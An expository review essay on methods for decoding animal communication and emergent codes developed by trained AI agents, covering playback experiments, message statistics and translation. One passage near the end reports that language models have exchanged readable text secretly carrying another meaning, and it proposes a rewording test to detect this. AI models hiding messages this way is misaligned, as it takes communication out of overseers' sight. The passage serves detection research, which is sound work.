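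Across the repertoire, similarity of meaning predicted the zebra finches' mistakes better than similarity of sound did. Elie won the 2026 Coller-Dolittle Prize for this finding. Tel Aviv University's *Do Zebra Finches Understand Meaning?* (2026) reports that finches classify calls "by meaning rather than sound", which slightly overstates the result because some of their mistakes did follow sound.

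The result depends on how the researchers measured acoustic similarity. If finches attend to features that the measurements missed, "tet" and the distance call might sound more alike to them than to us. An earlier study of finches' brains, *Sparse ensemble neural code for a complete vocal repertoire*, acknowledges the same possibility. It found that the activity of groups of neurons matched call types defined by behaviour better than call groups defined by acoustics alone.

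Finches might also link calls because they hear them in the same exchanges or feel the same way when they hear them. That would go beyond sorting by sound, but it might not require a concept of "contact". Frédéric Theunissen, the study's senior author, says the results show indirectly that birds "understand what they are saying". But the experiment tested what finches understand when listening, which may differ from what they intend when calling.

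Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with printed symbols, could answer more directly. In *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls, elicit affect-based and object-based mental representations*, Kanzi matched other bonobos' alarm calls to the symbols for "scare" and "snake", whether or not he knew the caller. He did not match food calls to suitable symbols. Few other animals could take this test, and learning human symbols may have changed how Kanzi thought about calls.

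### A twenty-minute exchange with a humpback whale

In most playback experiments, the sounds follow a fixed schedule whatever the animal does. In interactive playback, the researcher changes the next sound, or its timing, in response to the animal. *Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence* (McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange of this kind with Twain, a female humpback whale at least 38 years old.

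In August 2021, the team recorded a "whup", thought to be a contact call, from a group of nine whales off Alaska that included Twain. The next day, the team played this one recording from a boat. Twain began to call after three playbacks, and the team then timed each playback according to her calls. Over 20 minutes, the team played the recording 38 times and Twain called 36 times, staying within about 100 metres. The hydrophones picked up no whups in the 20 minutes before or after.

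Observers on the upper deck, who didn't know when the team was playing sounds, recorded how Twain breathed and moved. The researchers used these notes to divide the exchange into phases of engagement, agitation and disengagement. They also compared the gaps between calls. If the loudspeaker sounded 10 seconds after Twain's call and she answered 9 seconds later, the gaps would make up 53% and 47% of the total time, which counted as a match. Matches were about ten times as likely during engagement as during agitation.

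The exchange shows that a humpback may approach a recorded contact call and answer it for many minutes. The evidence that Twain deliberately matched the rhythm is weaker, because the researchers were adjusting their timing to hers and some of the regularity could have come from them. A stricter test would repeat the playbacks from one such exchange to another whale at the same times, so that their timing didn't depend on the second whale's calls.

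On earlier days, the researchers had played 15 archived recordings of whups and got no interaction. Perhaps Twain answered because the call was recent and came from a companion, or even from Twain herself, as the researchers suggest. Or perhaps one whale in 16 attempts happened to be inclined to interact. One whale and one successful recording aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

We also don't know what the exchange was about. For 20 minutes the researchers repeated a call whose meaning they didn't know, and they could change only its timing. A person who knew one foreign greeting and said it 38 times might also get replies, followed by agitation. McCowan and colleagues suggest that future systems should alter the sounds as well as the timing, so that researchers can see which changes keep the animal interested.

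Animals can also answer selectively when the playback schedule is fixed. *Social familiarity strengthens neural and vocal responses to conspecific calls* reports that male zebra finches, when played a shuffled series of calls, answered their female cage-mates more often and more quickly than strangers. Because the order didn't depend on the males' behaviour, any link between call and reply had to come from the males. Interactive playback, in which the animal's behaviour affects what is played, is more useful for signals that work only in an exchange, but it makes that link harder to interpret.

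### Machine-generated calls and the risk of harm

Synthetic calls let researchers change one feature at a time, such as the frequency bands of a sperm whale coda. Models such as WhAM can generate whole new codas, but these are harder to learn from because many features may change at once. If whales ignored a generated coda, it might be meaningless to them, or the model might have left out something that makes a coda sound real. If they fled, they might be responding to the coda's meaning or to a strange noise the model had added. Researchers would have to compare the generated coda with a natural coda played through the same equipment, and with a natural coda altered in known ways.

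Playback is also more likely to cause harm when nobody knows what a call does. A researcher who plays a vervet's leopard alarm can expect monkeys to run for the trees, and can avoid playing it when infants are far from their mothers, but has no such guidance when playing a newly generated whale call. Humpbacks learn songs from one another, so a convincing artificial song could in principle spread beyond the whales that first heard it.

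False alarms may be dangerous even if they do no immediate harm, because animals could learn to ignore real ones. Deshpande and colleagues describe an incident that shows the risk of ignoring a real alarm. During a clash between two vervet groups, a jackal stalked a monkey that was not involved. Other monkeys gave alarm calls, but monkeys away from the fighting hardly reacted, presumably because they took the calls to be part of the fight. The jackal's target escaped up a tree at the last moment.

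Researchers can limit these risks by leaving long gaps between trials and agreeing in advance when to stop. For *Bidirectional Interactions With Humpback Whale Singer Using Concrete Sound Elements*, a team off La Réunion stopped its boat 300 metres from a singing whale and turned off the engine. An observer watched for signs of disturbance, such as the whale stopping its song, breathing differently or moving away.

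The Twain exchange shows how precautions against bias can conflict with precautions against harm. The researchers at the loudspeaker couldn't see Twain's behaviour at the surface, and they kept playing the call throughout the phase they later labelled agitation. This made the behavioural evidence more trustworthy, but the people who could stop the sound didn't know she might be upset. Someone who can see the animal should be able to end the trial without telling the scorers why.

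### Calls that produce no visible response

Playback works best for calls that make animals act quickly, which is one reason so many experiments use alarms. Chimpanzees rest together for longer after hearing another chimpanzee's soft "hoo", so the call seems to mean "stay put". If a researcher played it to resting chimpanzees and they kept resting, she would find it hard to tell whether they had understood it. She could measure how long they stayed, but rest periods vary so much that she might need a great many trials.

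Other effects come too late for a short experiment to detect. Bonobos add a whistle to a loud hoot when they want to join another group, but they may not set off until 15 minutes later. They also rarely go unless the other group answers, so playing a single recorded call might have no effect even if every listener understood it.

The same response can also fit several meanings. In a 1971 study of crows, researchers tested five types of call but predicted that four of them would make birds approach the loudspeaker, so those four couldn't have been told apart even if every prediction had come true. A lack of response also isn't good evidence against a proposed meaning. Torresian crows did not approach when researchers played a call believed to be for mobbing, but crows may want to see a predator before they join in.

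Salis and colleagues estimate that after 65 years of research, biologists have used playback to test fewer than half of chimpanzees' call types and only one combination of calls. Elie's method could speed this up, since a finch can sort calls for a food reward without responding to them as it would in the wild. But the method requires captive animals that will learn the task, which rules out sperm whales.

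Playback tests only the listener. Fischer argues that monkeys can learn to attach meaning to almost any sound but have little control over the structure of the calls they make. A vervet's neighbours would run just as fast whether it called out of fear or to warn them, so playing back the call can't show why it called.

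## Applying the same tests to codes invented by artificial agents

Researchers can often find out why an artificial agent produces a message, because they can change the reward and retrain it. They can also check the methods that biologists use on animals against ground truth, and several of these methods have proved misleading.

### Long messages for common objects

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested Zipf's law of abbreviation, the tendency of common signals to be short. They trained pairs of neural networks on a sender-receiver game with 1,000 objects. The most common object came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousandth as often. The sender could send a message of up to 30 symbols, and the receiver had to identify the object from the message alone.

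The trained agents got more than 99% of the objects right, but nearly all their messages were close to the maximum length, and the most common objects got the longest ones. The table compares their codes with two others. Its averages give more weight to common objects, and its alphabets and lengths include the symbol that ends each message.

| Code | Average length with 5 symbols | Average length with 40 symbols |
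|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Random typing | 7.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained agents | 27.0 | 29.4 |

Before training, the senders chose symbols more or less at random, so their messages followed the law of abbreviation when the alphabet was small and every object had a different message. Once receivers had learned to interpret the messages, the messages violated the law. A biologist who used the law to identify the working communication system would have chosen the untrained one.

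The agents seem to use long messages because receivers can tell them apart more easily. Even an untrained receiver's internal responses differed more between the agents' long messages than between shorter codes. The senders also faced no penalty for extra symbols. When Chaabouni and colleagues added a small penalty for each symbol, the average message length with a 40-symbol alphabet fell from 29.4 to 7.2, and the messages followed Zipf's law of abbreviation. When the penalty was too large, the agents never learned to communicate.

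Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, produced a code closer to human languages by changing both agents. They penalized the sender for long messages only once the pair was communicating well, and they made the receiver guess the object after every symbol, which rewarded messages that were informative from the first symbol. The average message length, with every object counted equally, fell from 29.6 symbols to 5.5.

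Ueda and Taniguchi (2023) offered a later explanation in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*. They proved that the usual training objective contains a hidden assumption that all possible messages are equally likely. With 39 symbols and an end marker, each additional position multiplies the number of possible messages by 39, so about 97% of all messages of up to 30 symbols have the maximum length. An agent trained under this assumption therefore has no reason to keep its messages short.

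The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) treats the absence of the law of abbreviation in agents' codes as a mismatch with human language that researchers have since resolved by building in pressure for efficiency. Whether an unknown code follows the law is therefore better evidence about the pressure on the agents to be efficient than about whether their messages mean anything.

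### Cutting messages into segments

Researchers can divide agents' messages into segments much as they divide humpback song. One method calculates how uncertain the next symbol is after each string of symbols. This uncertainty usually falls as the string gets longer, so a rise suggests that a word has just ended.

The method always produces segments, even from random symbols, and nobody has a list of the true words in an emergent code. But researchers can change what the agents have to communicate about. Ueda and Taniguchi describe three checks from earlier work, using objects defined by attributes such as colour and shape:

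- If the objects have more attributes, messages should contain more segments.
- If each attribute has more possible values, the code should contain more distinct segments.
- Similar objects should get similar messages, and this should be clearer when we compare whole segments than when we compare single symbols.

Codes from agents trained in the usual way failed all three tests. Ueda and Taniguchi got more meaningful segments by replacing the hidden assumption with a model that learns which messages are likely. The earlier failures are a warning for whale research because the agents communicated successfully and the method found boundaries in their messages, but the segments between them weren't words. Researchers can't run the first two tests on humpbacks because they can't change what the whales sing about, if they sing about anything.

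### Looking for grammar

van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues (2020), in *The Grammar of Emergent Languages*, looked for larger structures. Their agents communicated about simple pictures of coloured shapes, using messages of up to 3, 5 or 10 symbols. One program grouped the symbols of each message into nested phrases. A second program merged similar kinds of phrase as long as this shortened the combined description of the grammar and the messages.

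The researchers ran the same programs on random strings, on the agents' own messages with the symbols shuffled, and on artificial languages. Because the grammar of the artificial languages was known, they could be used to check the programs' accuracy. One of the two phrase-finding programs recovered the known word classes in every language, while the other found only half of them in the most complex one. Biologists could test their own methods on artificial languages before applying them to animals.

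A good grammar should accept new messages from the same code and reject random strings. For messages of 3 and 5 symbols, the grammars accepted everything, which means the programs had found no useful rules. The agents using these messages still picked the right picture at least 95% of the time, so a code can carry plenty of information even when these methods can't find a useful grammar in it.

The longer messages had more structure. With 13 symbols in the alphabet, the grammar accepted 98% of new messages and only 3% of random strings. It needed about 79 basic groupings of symbols for the agents' messages, compared with 137 for the shuffled messages and 169 for the random ones. With 27 symbols, it needed 192 groupings for the agents' messages, 262 for the shuffled ones and 441 for the random ones, but the difference between the agents' messages and the shuffled ones wasn't statistically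 significant. A comparison with random strings alone would have made the code look much more structured.

Even the structured codes had almost no word classes, such as nouns or verbs. The researchers suggest that the symbols may be more like letters than words. Biologists face the same question about whether codas and syllables are more like letters or words, and knowing exactly where each symbol starts and ends doesn't answer it.

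### Extracting rules for what messages mean

A grammar describes how symbols combine, but not how they relate to the pictures. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents an algorithm that looks for those relations. It takes all the messages about pictures with a given property, such as containing a circle, and finds the positions where the symbol is always the same. It then discards any position where every other message has that symbol too, since such a position can't distinguish circles from anything else. The result is a list of patterns and the properties that go with them.

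In one test, each picture contained two shapes, each filled or empty, in various arrangements. With one image-processing method, seven of the ten symbols were the same in every message. The other three carried some information about which shapes were present and whether they were filled. No pattern corresponded to how the shapes were arranged, even though arrangement was one of the three properties that defined each picture. A person reading thousands of messages could easily have missed this omission.

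The method worked best on the drawings, where receivers picked the right image only 24% to 36% of the time. On photographs of people, animals and round objects, receivers were right about 95% of the time, but similar photographs showed little tendency to get similar messages. The algorithm still extracted 12 to 25 rules per sender from the photograph codes, compared with 6 to 10 from the drawing codes. Some of these rules tied an entire message to a single property, such as skateboarding.

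Some of the rules may be accidental, because a message that the sender used for only a few photographs could match a property by chance. Vanderplaetse and colleagues don't report a shuffled control, which would show how often this happens. The algorithm can also find only properties that someone has listed, just as the fruit bat researchers could find only the contexts they had labelled. Most importantly, the rules connect messages with what the sender saw, which doesn't show whether the receiver uses those rules.

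### Messages that inform but have no effect

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separated these two questions. It defined positive signalling as messages reflecting what the sender sees or does, and positive listening as messages changing what the receiver does. It found that most measures then in use tested only positive signalling.

In a hypothetical version of the cup-and-shoe game, the receiver has its own camera. The sender sends X for every cup and Y for every shoe, and the receiver picks whatever the camera shows. The experimenter runs 1,000 rounds normally and another 1,000 in which she swaps X and Y before they reach the receiver.

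| Object | Symbol received | Rounds | Receiver picks cup | Receiver picks shoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | X (as sent) | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Shoe | Y (as sent) | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Cup | Y (swapped) | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Shoe | X (swapped) | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The swapped rounds show that the symbol has no effect on the receiver's choice. In the normal rounds, the symbol carries one bit about the object, the most it could, and perfectly predicts the receiver's choice, so anyone who saw only those rounds would conclude that the receiver was acting on the sender's symbol.

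Lowe and colleagues measure this with the causal influence of communication. In a simplified form, it is

influence = Σ p(m) Σ p(a|m) log₂ [p(a|m) ÷ p(a)]

Here p(m) is how often the sender uses message m, and p(a|m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a when the experimenter sets the message to m and changes nothing else. The probability p(a) is the average of p(a|m) over the messages. With the cup on the table, the receiver picks it after either symbol, so every logarithm is log₂ 1 and the influence is 0. If we removed the camera and the receiver then picked the cup 90% of the time after X and 10% after Y, the influence would be about 0.53 bits.

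Something like the camera example happened in their experiments. Two agents exchanged messages and then each chose an action. Both could see the payoffs, which changed every round. The messages predicted the sender's own next action with a score of 0.202, where 0 means no connection and about 0.69 is the maximum for two actions. The researchers then trained new agents while replacing every message with a random symbol before it arrived. The score was still 0.198, even though the original messages could not affect the receiver.

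This happened because the same layers of the sender's network produced both the action and the message, so whatever pushed the agent towards an action also affected the symbol. With separate networks for the two, the score fell to 0.028. These messages were not signals in the sense defined at the start, because the senders didn't produce them for their effect on a receiver. They resemble a squirrel's barks that last longer only because the squirrel is more frightened.

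The messages were also of little use to the receivers. A program predicting one agent's action from the payoffs did about as well without that agent's message as with it. Calls may be of similarly little use to two bats quarrelling at close range, since each can already tell what the other is angry about.

### Replacing a message as a form of playback

When the experimenter swaps X for Y, she presents a message without the event that normally goes with it, as a biologist does when playing a call through a loudspeaker. Unlike a field biologist, she can also try every possible message and restore the receiver to exactly the same state before each trial, so the receiver can't get used to the test or become upset by it.

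Lowe and colleagues tried this on 1,000 games for each size of payoff table. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of games with two possible actions and in 99.9% of games with eight. By contrast, *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) used the same kind of measure to show that its receiver responded to messages. Lazaridou and Baroni cite a finding that high causal influence is necessary and sufficient for positive listening.

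To find out whether messages help artificial agents, researchers should train one set of agents with messages and another without. Lowe and colleagues advise against the simplest test, which is to silence the messages and see whether the agents do worse. A network may fail when it receives a blank input it never encountered in training, even if the messages had been of no use to it. Playback experiments have a similar problem, because animals may react to a strange noise just because it is strange.

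Averaging over situations can hide a message's effect on the receiver. Suppose a sender always truthfully announces its next move, and the receiver always makes the best reply. If the payoffs change at random, the best reply to the same announcement will be one action in half the games and the other action in the rest. Over all the games, the announcement and the reply will seem unrelated, although the receiver relies on the announcement every time. The same problem arises with vervets that respond differently to an eagle alarm when they are on the ground than when they are in a tree. Researchers can avoid it by changing the message while keeping the situation fixed.

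Rita and colleagues replaced single symbols instead of whole messages. In codes from ordinary training, a random replacement made the receiver identify the wrong object for only 11% of the symbols, or about three in a message of nearly 30. Chaabouni and colleagues had found that similar codes repeated symbols much more than the symbols' frequencies would produce by chance. Much of the structure in these codes may therefore be in symbols the receiver doesn't need.

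But 11% probably underestimates how much of the message the receiver uses. If a message contains the same symbol five times, the receiver may still recognise the message after one of the five has changed. To find out whether the repetition matters, a researcher would have to replace all five at once.

Positive listening is also a weak test, as *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) points out. Any change in behaviour counts, even an unhelpful one. Replacing messages can show that a receiver uses them, but the researcher still has to work out what the receiver takes them to mean.

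### Communicating about noise

The 2026 agents that identified photographs with 95% accuracy must have been communicating about something, even though their messages had little to do with the listed properties. An older experiment, *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018), suggests one possibility. Agents were trained on pairs of photographs of 463 kinds of object, and the sender used one of 100 symbols to tell the receiver which photograph was the target.

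In one version, both agents saw the same two photographs. In a harder version, they saw different photographs of the same kinds of object, so the sender might see one beaver and the receiver another. Researchers designed this version to make the agents communicate about beavers rather than, say, the brightness of a particular picture.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with pairs of images made of random noise. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Agents trained on identical photographs were right 95% of the time, and those trained on different photographs 87%. The second group did better on noise than on new photographs of the kind they had trained with (83%).

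The agents apparently learned to compare low-level properties of the two images. When the researchers swapped which noise image was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. A symbol could therefore mean something like "the one with more of this property" and apply to a beaver in one round and a bayonet in the next. An analyst who tried to match each symbol with a kind of object would miss this comparison.

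The two agents agreed closely about which images were alike. In the version with identical photographs, their internal measures of similarity correlated at 0.98 with each other, but each correlated at only 0.33 with the similarities in the visual information they started from. They treated two similar photographs of avocados as very different, and a photograph of a cabin in a field as nearly the same as one of a telephone. Agreement between sender and receiver is therefore no evidence that they categorize things as we do.

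The agents in this experiment got their visual information from a separate network that didn't change during training. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) argues that studies with this setup tell us how messages relate to the input, not to the agents' own perception of it. Success on noise also doesn't prove that messages about photographs contain nothing about objects.

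Messages from more recent agents correspond only partly to categories of object. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* examined messages about photographs that each contained a single kind of object. For 67% of the messages, more than half of the photographs that received the message belonged to one broad category, such as animals. For only 23% of the messages, more than nine-tenths of the photographs did. The messages carry information about categories, but the agents may be relying on something else that correlates with them.

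### Coordinating without shared meanings

Even a code that works perfectly whichever agent is sending may not have one meaning per symbol. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a sender sees a red or green light and a receiver, in a separate room, opens or closes a switch. Both agents gain or lose a point depending on the combination of light and switch position. They take turns in the two roles, but neither sees what the other sees or does, and neither knows which combinations gain a point. Suppose red requires opening the switch and green requires closing it.

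| | Sends for red | Sends for green | On receiving X | On receiving Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | X | Y | closes | opens |
| Agent B | Y | X | opens | closes |

Every round succeeds. When A sees red, it sends X and B opens the switch. When B sees red, it sends Y and A opens the switch. But if A received X, its own message for red, it would close the switch. In 1,000 runs of the experiment with two agents, the pairs earned the full reward after 10,000 rounds, but on average the receiver did what the sender would have done with the same symbol only about half the time. The receiver always did so in roughly 40% of runs and never did in another 40%.

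It's debatable whether this is a misunderstanding, since each receiver does what the sender's light requires. We could equally say that the pair has two codes, one for each direction. Either way, pooling the messages from both agents can mislead an analyst, because X then goes with red half the time and seems to carry no information. If she separates the messages by sender, she can see that X carries a full bit. Pooling elephant rumbles may mislead analysts in the same way if different callers use different labels for the same elephant.

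The difference became visible when a third agent joined. Pairs that shared their interpretations adapted to it, but the others did not, and the average reward after another 10,000 rounds was only 0.80 out of 1. This may be partly because the agents had stopped trying random choices after the first 5,000 rounds. Agents that kept experimenting might have recovered.

Groups of three agents that all communicated with one another from the start almost never had this problem. In a group of agents A, B and C, C has to interpret messages from both A and B, and it keeps one interpretation for each symbol, so A and B must use the symbols in the same way. The same argument applies to every pair. When two of the three agents couldn't communicate with each other, the mismatch returned. It also appeared among four agents in two groups that communicated only with each other, so a larger population isn't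 enough to prevent it.

Researchers studying animals or artificial agents can test whether a listener that has never dealt with the caller responds suitably. Such a response is better evidence of a common code than one from a regular partner, which may depend on habits that only those two share.

### Translation into English without examples

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* also tested, on a small scale, whether a code can be translated from recordings alone. Its researchers included Goldwasser and Paradise, who had worked on the theory for whales. They trained a translation program on six-symbol messages about photographs and, separately, on English captions, without telling it which caption went with which message. They scored each translation by its best match among five human captions for the photograph. On BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0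 to 100, the codes averaged between 6.1 and 9.2, depending on how similar the images in the game were. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, and Chinese captions translated by the same method scored 5.7, though the program had far less Chinese text to learn from. A program that rates how well a text fits an image gave the best translations 0.19, compared with 0.15 for those from untrained agents and 0.29 for human captions. The translations often named the main subject but sometimes invented details, such as a mouse beside a laptop. The task was much easier than translating whale communication, because the English captions described the same collection of photographs that the agents communicated about. People's captions also describe what they noticed in a photograph, which may not be what the sender conveyed. The researchers leave a more direct test to future work. A program would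 translate a message into English and back into the code, and the receiver's response would show whether the details had survived.

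## How far animals are a good precedent for artificial agents

Biologists were studying signals whose meanings they didn't know long before researchers trained neural networks to communicate, and some of the same problems arise with artificial agents. Bat researchers had to worry that "feeding" and "mating" might be human categories rather than the bats' own. Researchers have a similar reason to doubt that an artificial agent's symbol means "beaver", because the agents communicated about random noise nearly as well as about photographs.

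Lazaridou and Baroni describe a code whose symbols seem to have separate meanings, like words in a dictionary. Its message for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, in which 5261 went with food, 2250 with baked food and 5211 with pizza. Other agents had to communicate about attributes such as colour and shape. They settled on a code with one symbol for "blue" and another for "round" only when researchers allowed them very few symbols and also removed one agent's memory. An analyst studying an unknown code therefore can't assume that it has a word for "blue".

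The biologists' checks carry over to artificial agents better than their guesses about meaning, because the checks don't depend on who is communicating. Shuffling destroys the order of a sequence whether whales or networks produced it, and researchers can replace a message to test how any receiver responds. Researchers who study emergent codes could use such checks more often. Kondylidis and colleagues note that in most studies, researchers don't check whether agents interpret symbols the same way, as long as the agents succeed at their task.

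### Practice for signals from space

Some researchers see agents' codes as practice for the harder task of deciphering an extraterrestrial language. University of Southampton's *Could we ever decode an alien language?* (2024) describes an article by Olaf Lipinski, who studied how agents develop codes and argued that this work could help with that task. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), a workshop report on signs of alien technology, had already called for researchers in linguistics, animal communication, information theory and cryptography to study together what is possible in any communication system.

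Douglas Vakoch, who leads an organisation that wants to send messages to extraterrestrials, once thought linguistics irrelevant to the task because, he told Scientific American, he had assumed human languages were too dependent on our biology and history. Artificial agents are an easier case than aliens, because much of what they learn from comes from people. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, the sender and receiver shared a vision network that had first been trained on photographs sorted into human categories.

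Brooks, Janin and colleagues (2025), in *A Firefly-inspired Model for Deciphering the Alien*, start from an animal instead. Male fireflies flash in patterns that distinguish them from other species nearby, but flashing uses energy and attracts predators. The researchers replaced the other fireflies with 158 pulsars, which are dead stars that emit regular radio pulses, and looked for an artificial signal that would stand out cheaply. They minimised a cost:

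C = w·s + (1 − w)·e

Here s is the signal's average similarity to the pulsars, e is the fraction of time it is on, and w is the importance of standing out. All three lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one signal has s = 0.4 and e = 0.1, while another has s = 0.3 and e = 0.3. The first scores better when w = 0.5 (0.25 against 0.30, where lower is better), but the second scores better when w = 0.8 (0.30 against 0.34).

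Brooks and colleagues argue that we could recognise such a signal without knowing what it means. Recognising it would tell us about its structure, and would depend on the sender wanting to be noticed, which the researchers acknowledge may not be true of aliens. It may not be true of artificial agents either. If a pair of agents is rewarded only for picking the right photograph, nothing in its training encourages messages that stand out to anyone else.

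### Whether to expect compositional codes

Many researchers treat compositionality as the main sign that an emergent code is becoming like language. *Biology and Compositionality* (LaCroix, 2019) argues that biology supports a different goal.

According to LaCroix, the main evidence for compositional animal signals at the time came from a few species of African forest monkey. Their last common ancestor with the apes lived about 25 million years ago. If that ancestor could combine calls this way, nearly all its other descendants must have lost the ability. The forest monkeys must also have kept it almost unchanged for more than 20 million years, while the human line turned it into full language in the last two million or less. LaCroix finds this implausible and concludes that, if language evolved gradually, it didn't grow out of simple compositional calls.

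LaCroix proposes that researchers study reflexivity, the use of existing signals to shape new ones. For example, agents that already had symbols for "cup" and "shoe" might reuse them to communicate about a box. Each new convention could then make the next one easier to learn.

The experiments on Japanese tits and the bonobo study make compositional calls look less rare than LaCroix thought, though both are disputed. Neither refutes the argument about ancestry, since tits and bonobos could have evolved the ability separately. But that argument is about how human language arose, and engineers don't have to develop agents' codes the same way, so an agent could benefit from a compositional code even if no monkey ever had one.

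LaCroix's conclusion is more useful as a warning to analysts. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) reports that neural agents, unlike people, can communicate well about new things without a compositional code. If agents succeed with objects they have never encountered, an analyst might reasonably look for reusable words in their messages, but there might not be any.

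### Access to the agents

The difference that helps decoding most is that researchers can copy an agent, rerun it and record everything it does. Recordings of whales are scarce, but a pair of agents can produce as many messages as the available computing power allows. Even unlimited recordings don't remove every ambiguity, as the translation theorems show, but researchers can also choose what the sender sees to collect examples that would settle doubtful cases.

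Researchers can also look inside the agents. In the cup-and-shoe game, a researcher could find an internal value in the receiver that is high after X and low after Y. She could then send X, force the value low, and see whether the receiver picks the object it normally picks after Y. If it did, she would know one of the steps by which the symbol affects the choice, whereas a playback experiment measures only the choice.

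This access matters most when there are no separate signals to study. Lazaridou and Baroni explain that some agents exchange lists of continuously varying numbers instead of symbols, which in effect joins the two networks into one larger network. Methods for cutting a stream of calls into units would help little here, and the analyst's task would be closer to finding out what one part of a brain passes to another.

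### Knowing what a signal might be about

Animals are easier to make guesses about than artificial agents. Like us, they have bodies that need food and can be injured, and many care for their young. When a vervet calls and its neighbours run up a tree, a biologist suspects a predator before analysing any recordings. She may be wrong about the details, but she has a short list of hypotheses to test.

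Researchers know an agent's reward exactly, whereas they are less sure what a whale wants. But they can't infer from the reward which features of the world the agent uses to earn it. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that agents could tell photographs apart by comparing the brightness of small patches, perhaps with only two symbols. Such a code would be adequate for the agents, but not for an animal that had to find food or avoid leopards. The subject of an agent's message is therefore harder to guess than that of an animal's, even though the researcher designed the agent's task.

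### Codes that change

A biologist who returns to the same colony next summer can usually expect to hear much the same calls, but agents that start training again from different random settings may invent a different code. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* trained several pairs of agents on the same game and translated their messages about the same photographs. How well a photograph's message translated for one pair was almost unrelated to how well it translated for another. The paper concludes that each pair had developed its own code. This evidence is indirect, because it compares the quality of translations instead of the codes themselves, but it fits the cup-and-shoe game, where the players reach one of two codes by chance.

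Agents' codes are harder to decode in the long run because another round of training may make a dictionary useless. Researchers can keep a copy of the old agents, but that only helps them understand those agents.

A code can also change while it remains in use. Chrupała (2026) simulated this with bee-like agents in *The rise and evolution of a referential code*. Some honeybees dance on horizontal combs and point straight at the food. Others dance on vertical combs, where they can't point at it, so the angle between the dance and the vertical represents the angle between the food and the sun. Chrupała began with colonies that pointed directly, then added a benefit for vertical combs. In favourable conditions, which depended mainly on the size of that benefit and of the mutations, the colonies switched to the second code without communication breaking down. Biologists dispute whether real bees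 made the change in this order. Because senders and receivers may keep succeeding while their code changes, an analyst can't treat their success as evidence that an old dictionary still works.

### Agents that begin with English

Language models already have a human language when they start to communicate. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), models play a sender-receiver game while their networks stay fixed and only their written instructions change. An analyst can begin by reading the messages, which people who study whales can't do.

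When agents' messages are readable, a researcher can stop too soon, before looking for a second meaning. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) cites work in which language models exchanged readable text that secretly carried another meaning. Sperm whale codas don't pose this problem because they have no obvious English reading. To look for a hidden meaning, a researcher could reword each message while keeping its ordinary meaning. If the receiver then acted differently, something in the original wording must have mattered. This wouldn't prove that the models were hiding anything, because language models may also respond to harmless changes in wording.

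### Decoding with part of the situation hidden

An observer of animals often hears a call and sees what the listener does, but misses what the caller saw. Observers of agents may face the same problem outside the laboratory. Cope and McBurney study a simple version in which a speaker sees a goal on a grid and sends a message, and a listener walks to the goal. The observer sees the message and the listener's moves, but not the goal or where the listener started.

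The method assumes that the listener takes a shortest route. Suppose the grid is four by four and the speaker sends the same message in three rounds.

| Listener's moves | Where the goal could be | Squares left after combining rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, up | Two right-hand columns, top three rows | 6 |
| Right, right, right | Right-hand column | 3 |
| Up, up, up | Top row | 1 |

In the first round, the listener must have started in one of the two left-hand columns, or it would have hit the edge. It can't have started in the top row either. This leaves six possible goals. The other two rounds narrow these to the top right-hand corner, so the observer has worked out what the message refers to without seeing the goal.

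Checking every possibility takes too long in a more complicated world, so Cope and McBurney trained a network instead. The network predicts the goal from the message, and the starting square from the message and the moves. It then simulates a good player from that square, and training reduces the difference between the simulated moves and the real ones. On a grid of 25 squares, the network identified 12 goals exactly, missed 12 by one step and missed one by two steps. Random guesses would be right 4% of the time and within one step about 17% of the time, so even the network's mistakes contained useful information.

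Several conditions made the test easier. The simulated player came from the same trained network as the real one, and the researchers assigned each message one fixed meaning instead of letting agents invent the messages. Cope and McBurney call the results preliminary and say it is unclear how well the method would work in more complex environments.

The method is hard to apply to animals mainly because it assumes good play. If the listener in the table took one mistaken step left before the round ended, the observer would rule out the right-hand column and have no squares left. Vervets often do the equivalent, since in most of the leopard playbacks no monkey ran into a tree. A probabilistic version could tolerate some mistakes, but it would still need a good account of what vervets want and can do. Researchers can specify both exactly for agents they have trained, so the method should suit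 agents better.

### Simulated electric fish as a bridge

In *Proposal: Deciphering Electrocommunication with MARL and Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2025), Satpreet Singh and colleagues at Harvard propose using artificial agents to decode animal communication. They argue that animal signals and human language are too different for direct translation. They would instead train simulated animals using multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn from rewards in a shared world. Because they can record the simulated animals' circumstances and internal states completely, they would translate between the simulated signals and the real ones.

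*Understanding Electro-communication and Electro-sensing in Weakly Electric Fish* (Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of fish that emit brief electric pulses both to sense their surroundings and to communicate. Each agent is a simulated fish that can move, turn, emit a pulse or bite another fish at each step. It detects distortions in its own pulses, weak background fields and the pulses of others. It is rewarded for finding food and penalized in fights by an amount that depends on which fish is dominant, but it is not directly rewarded for communicating.

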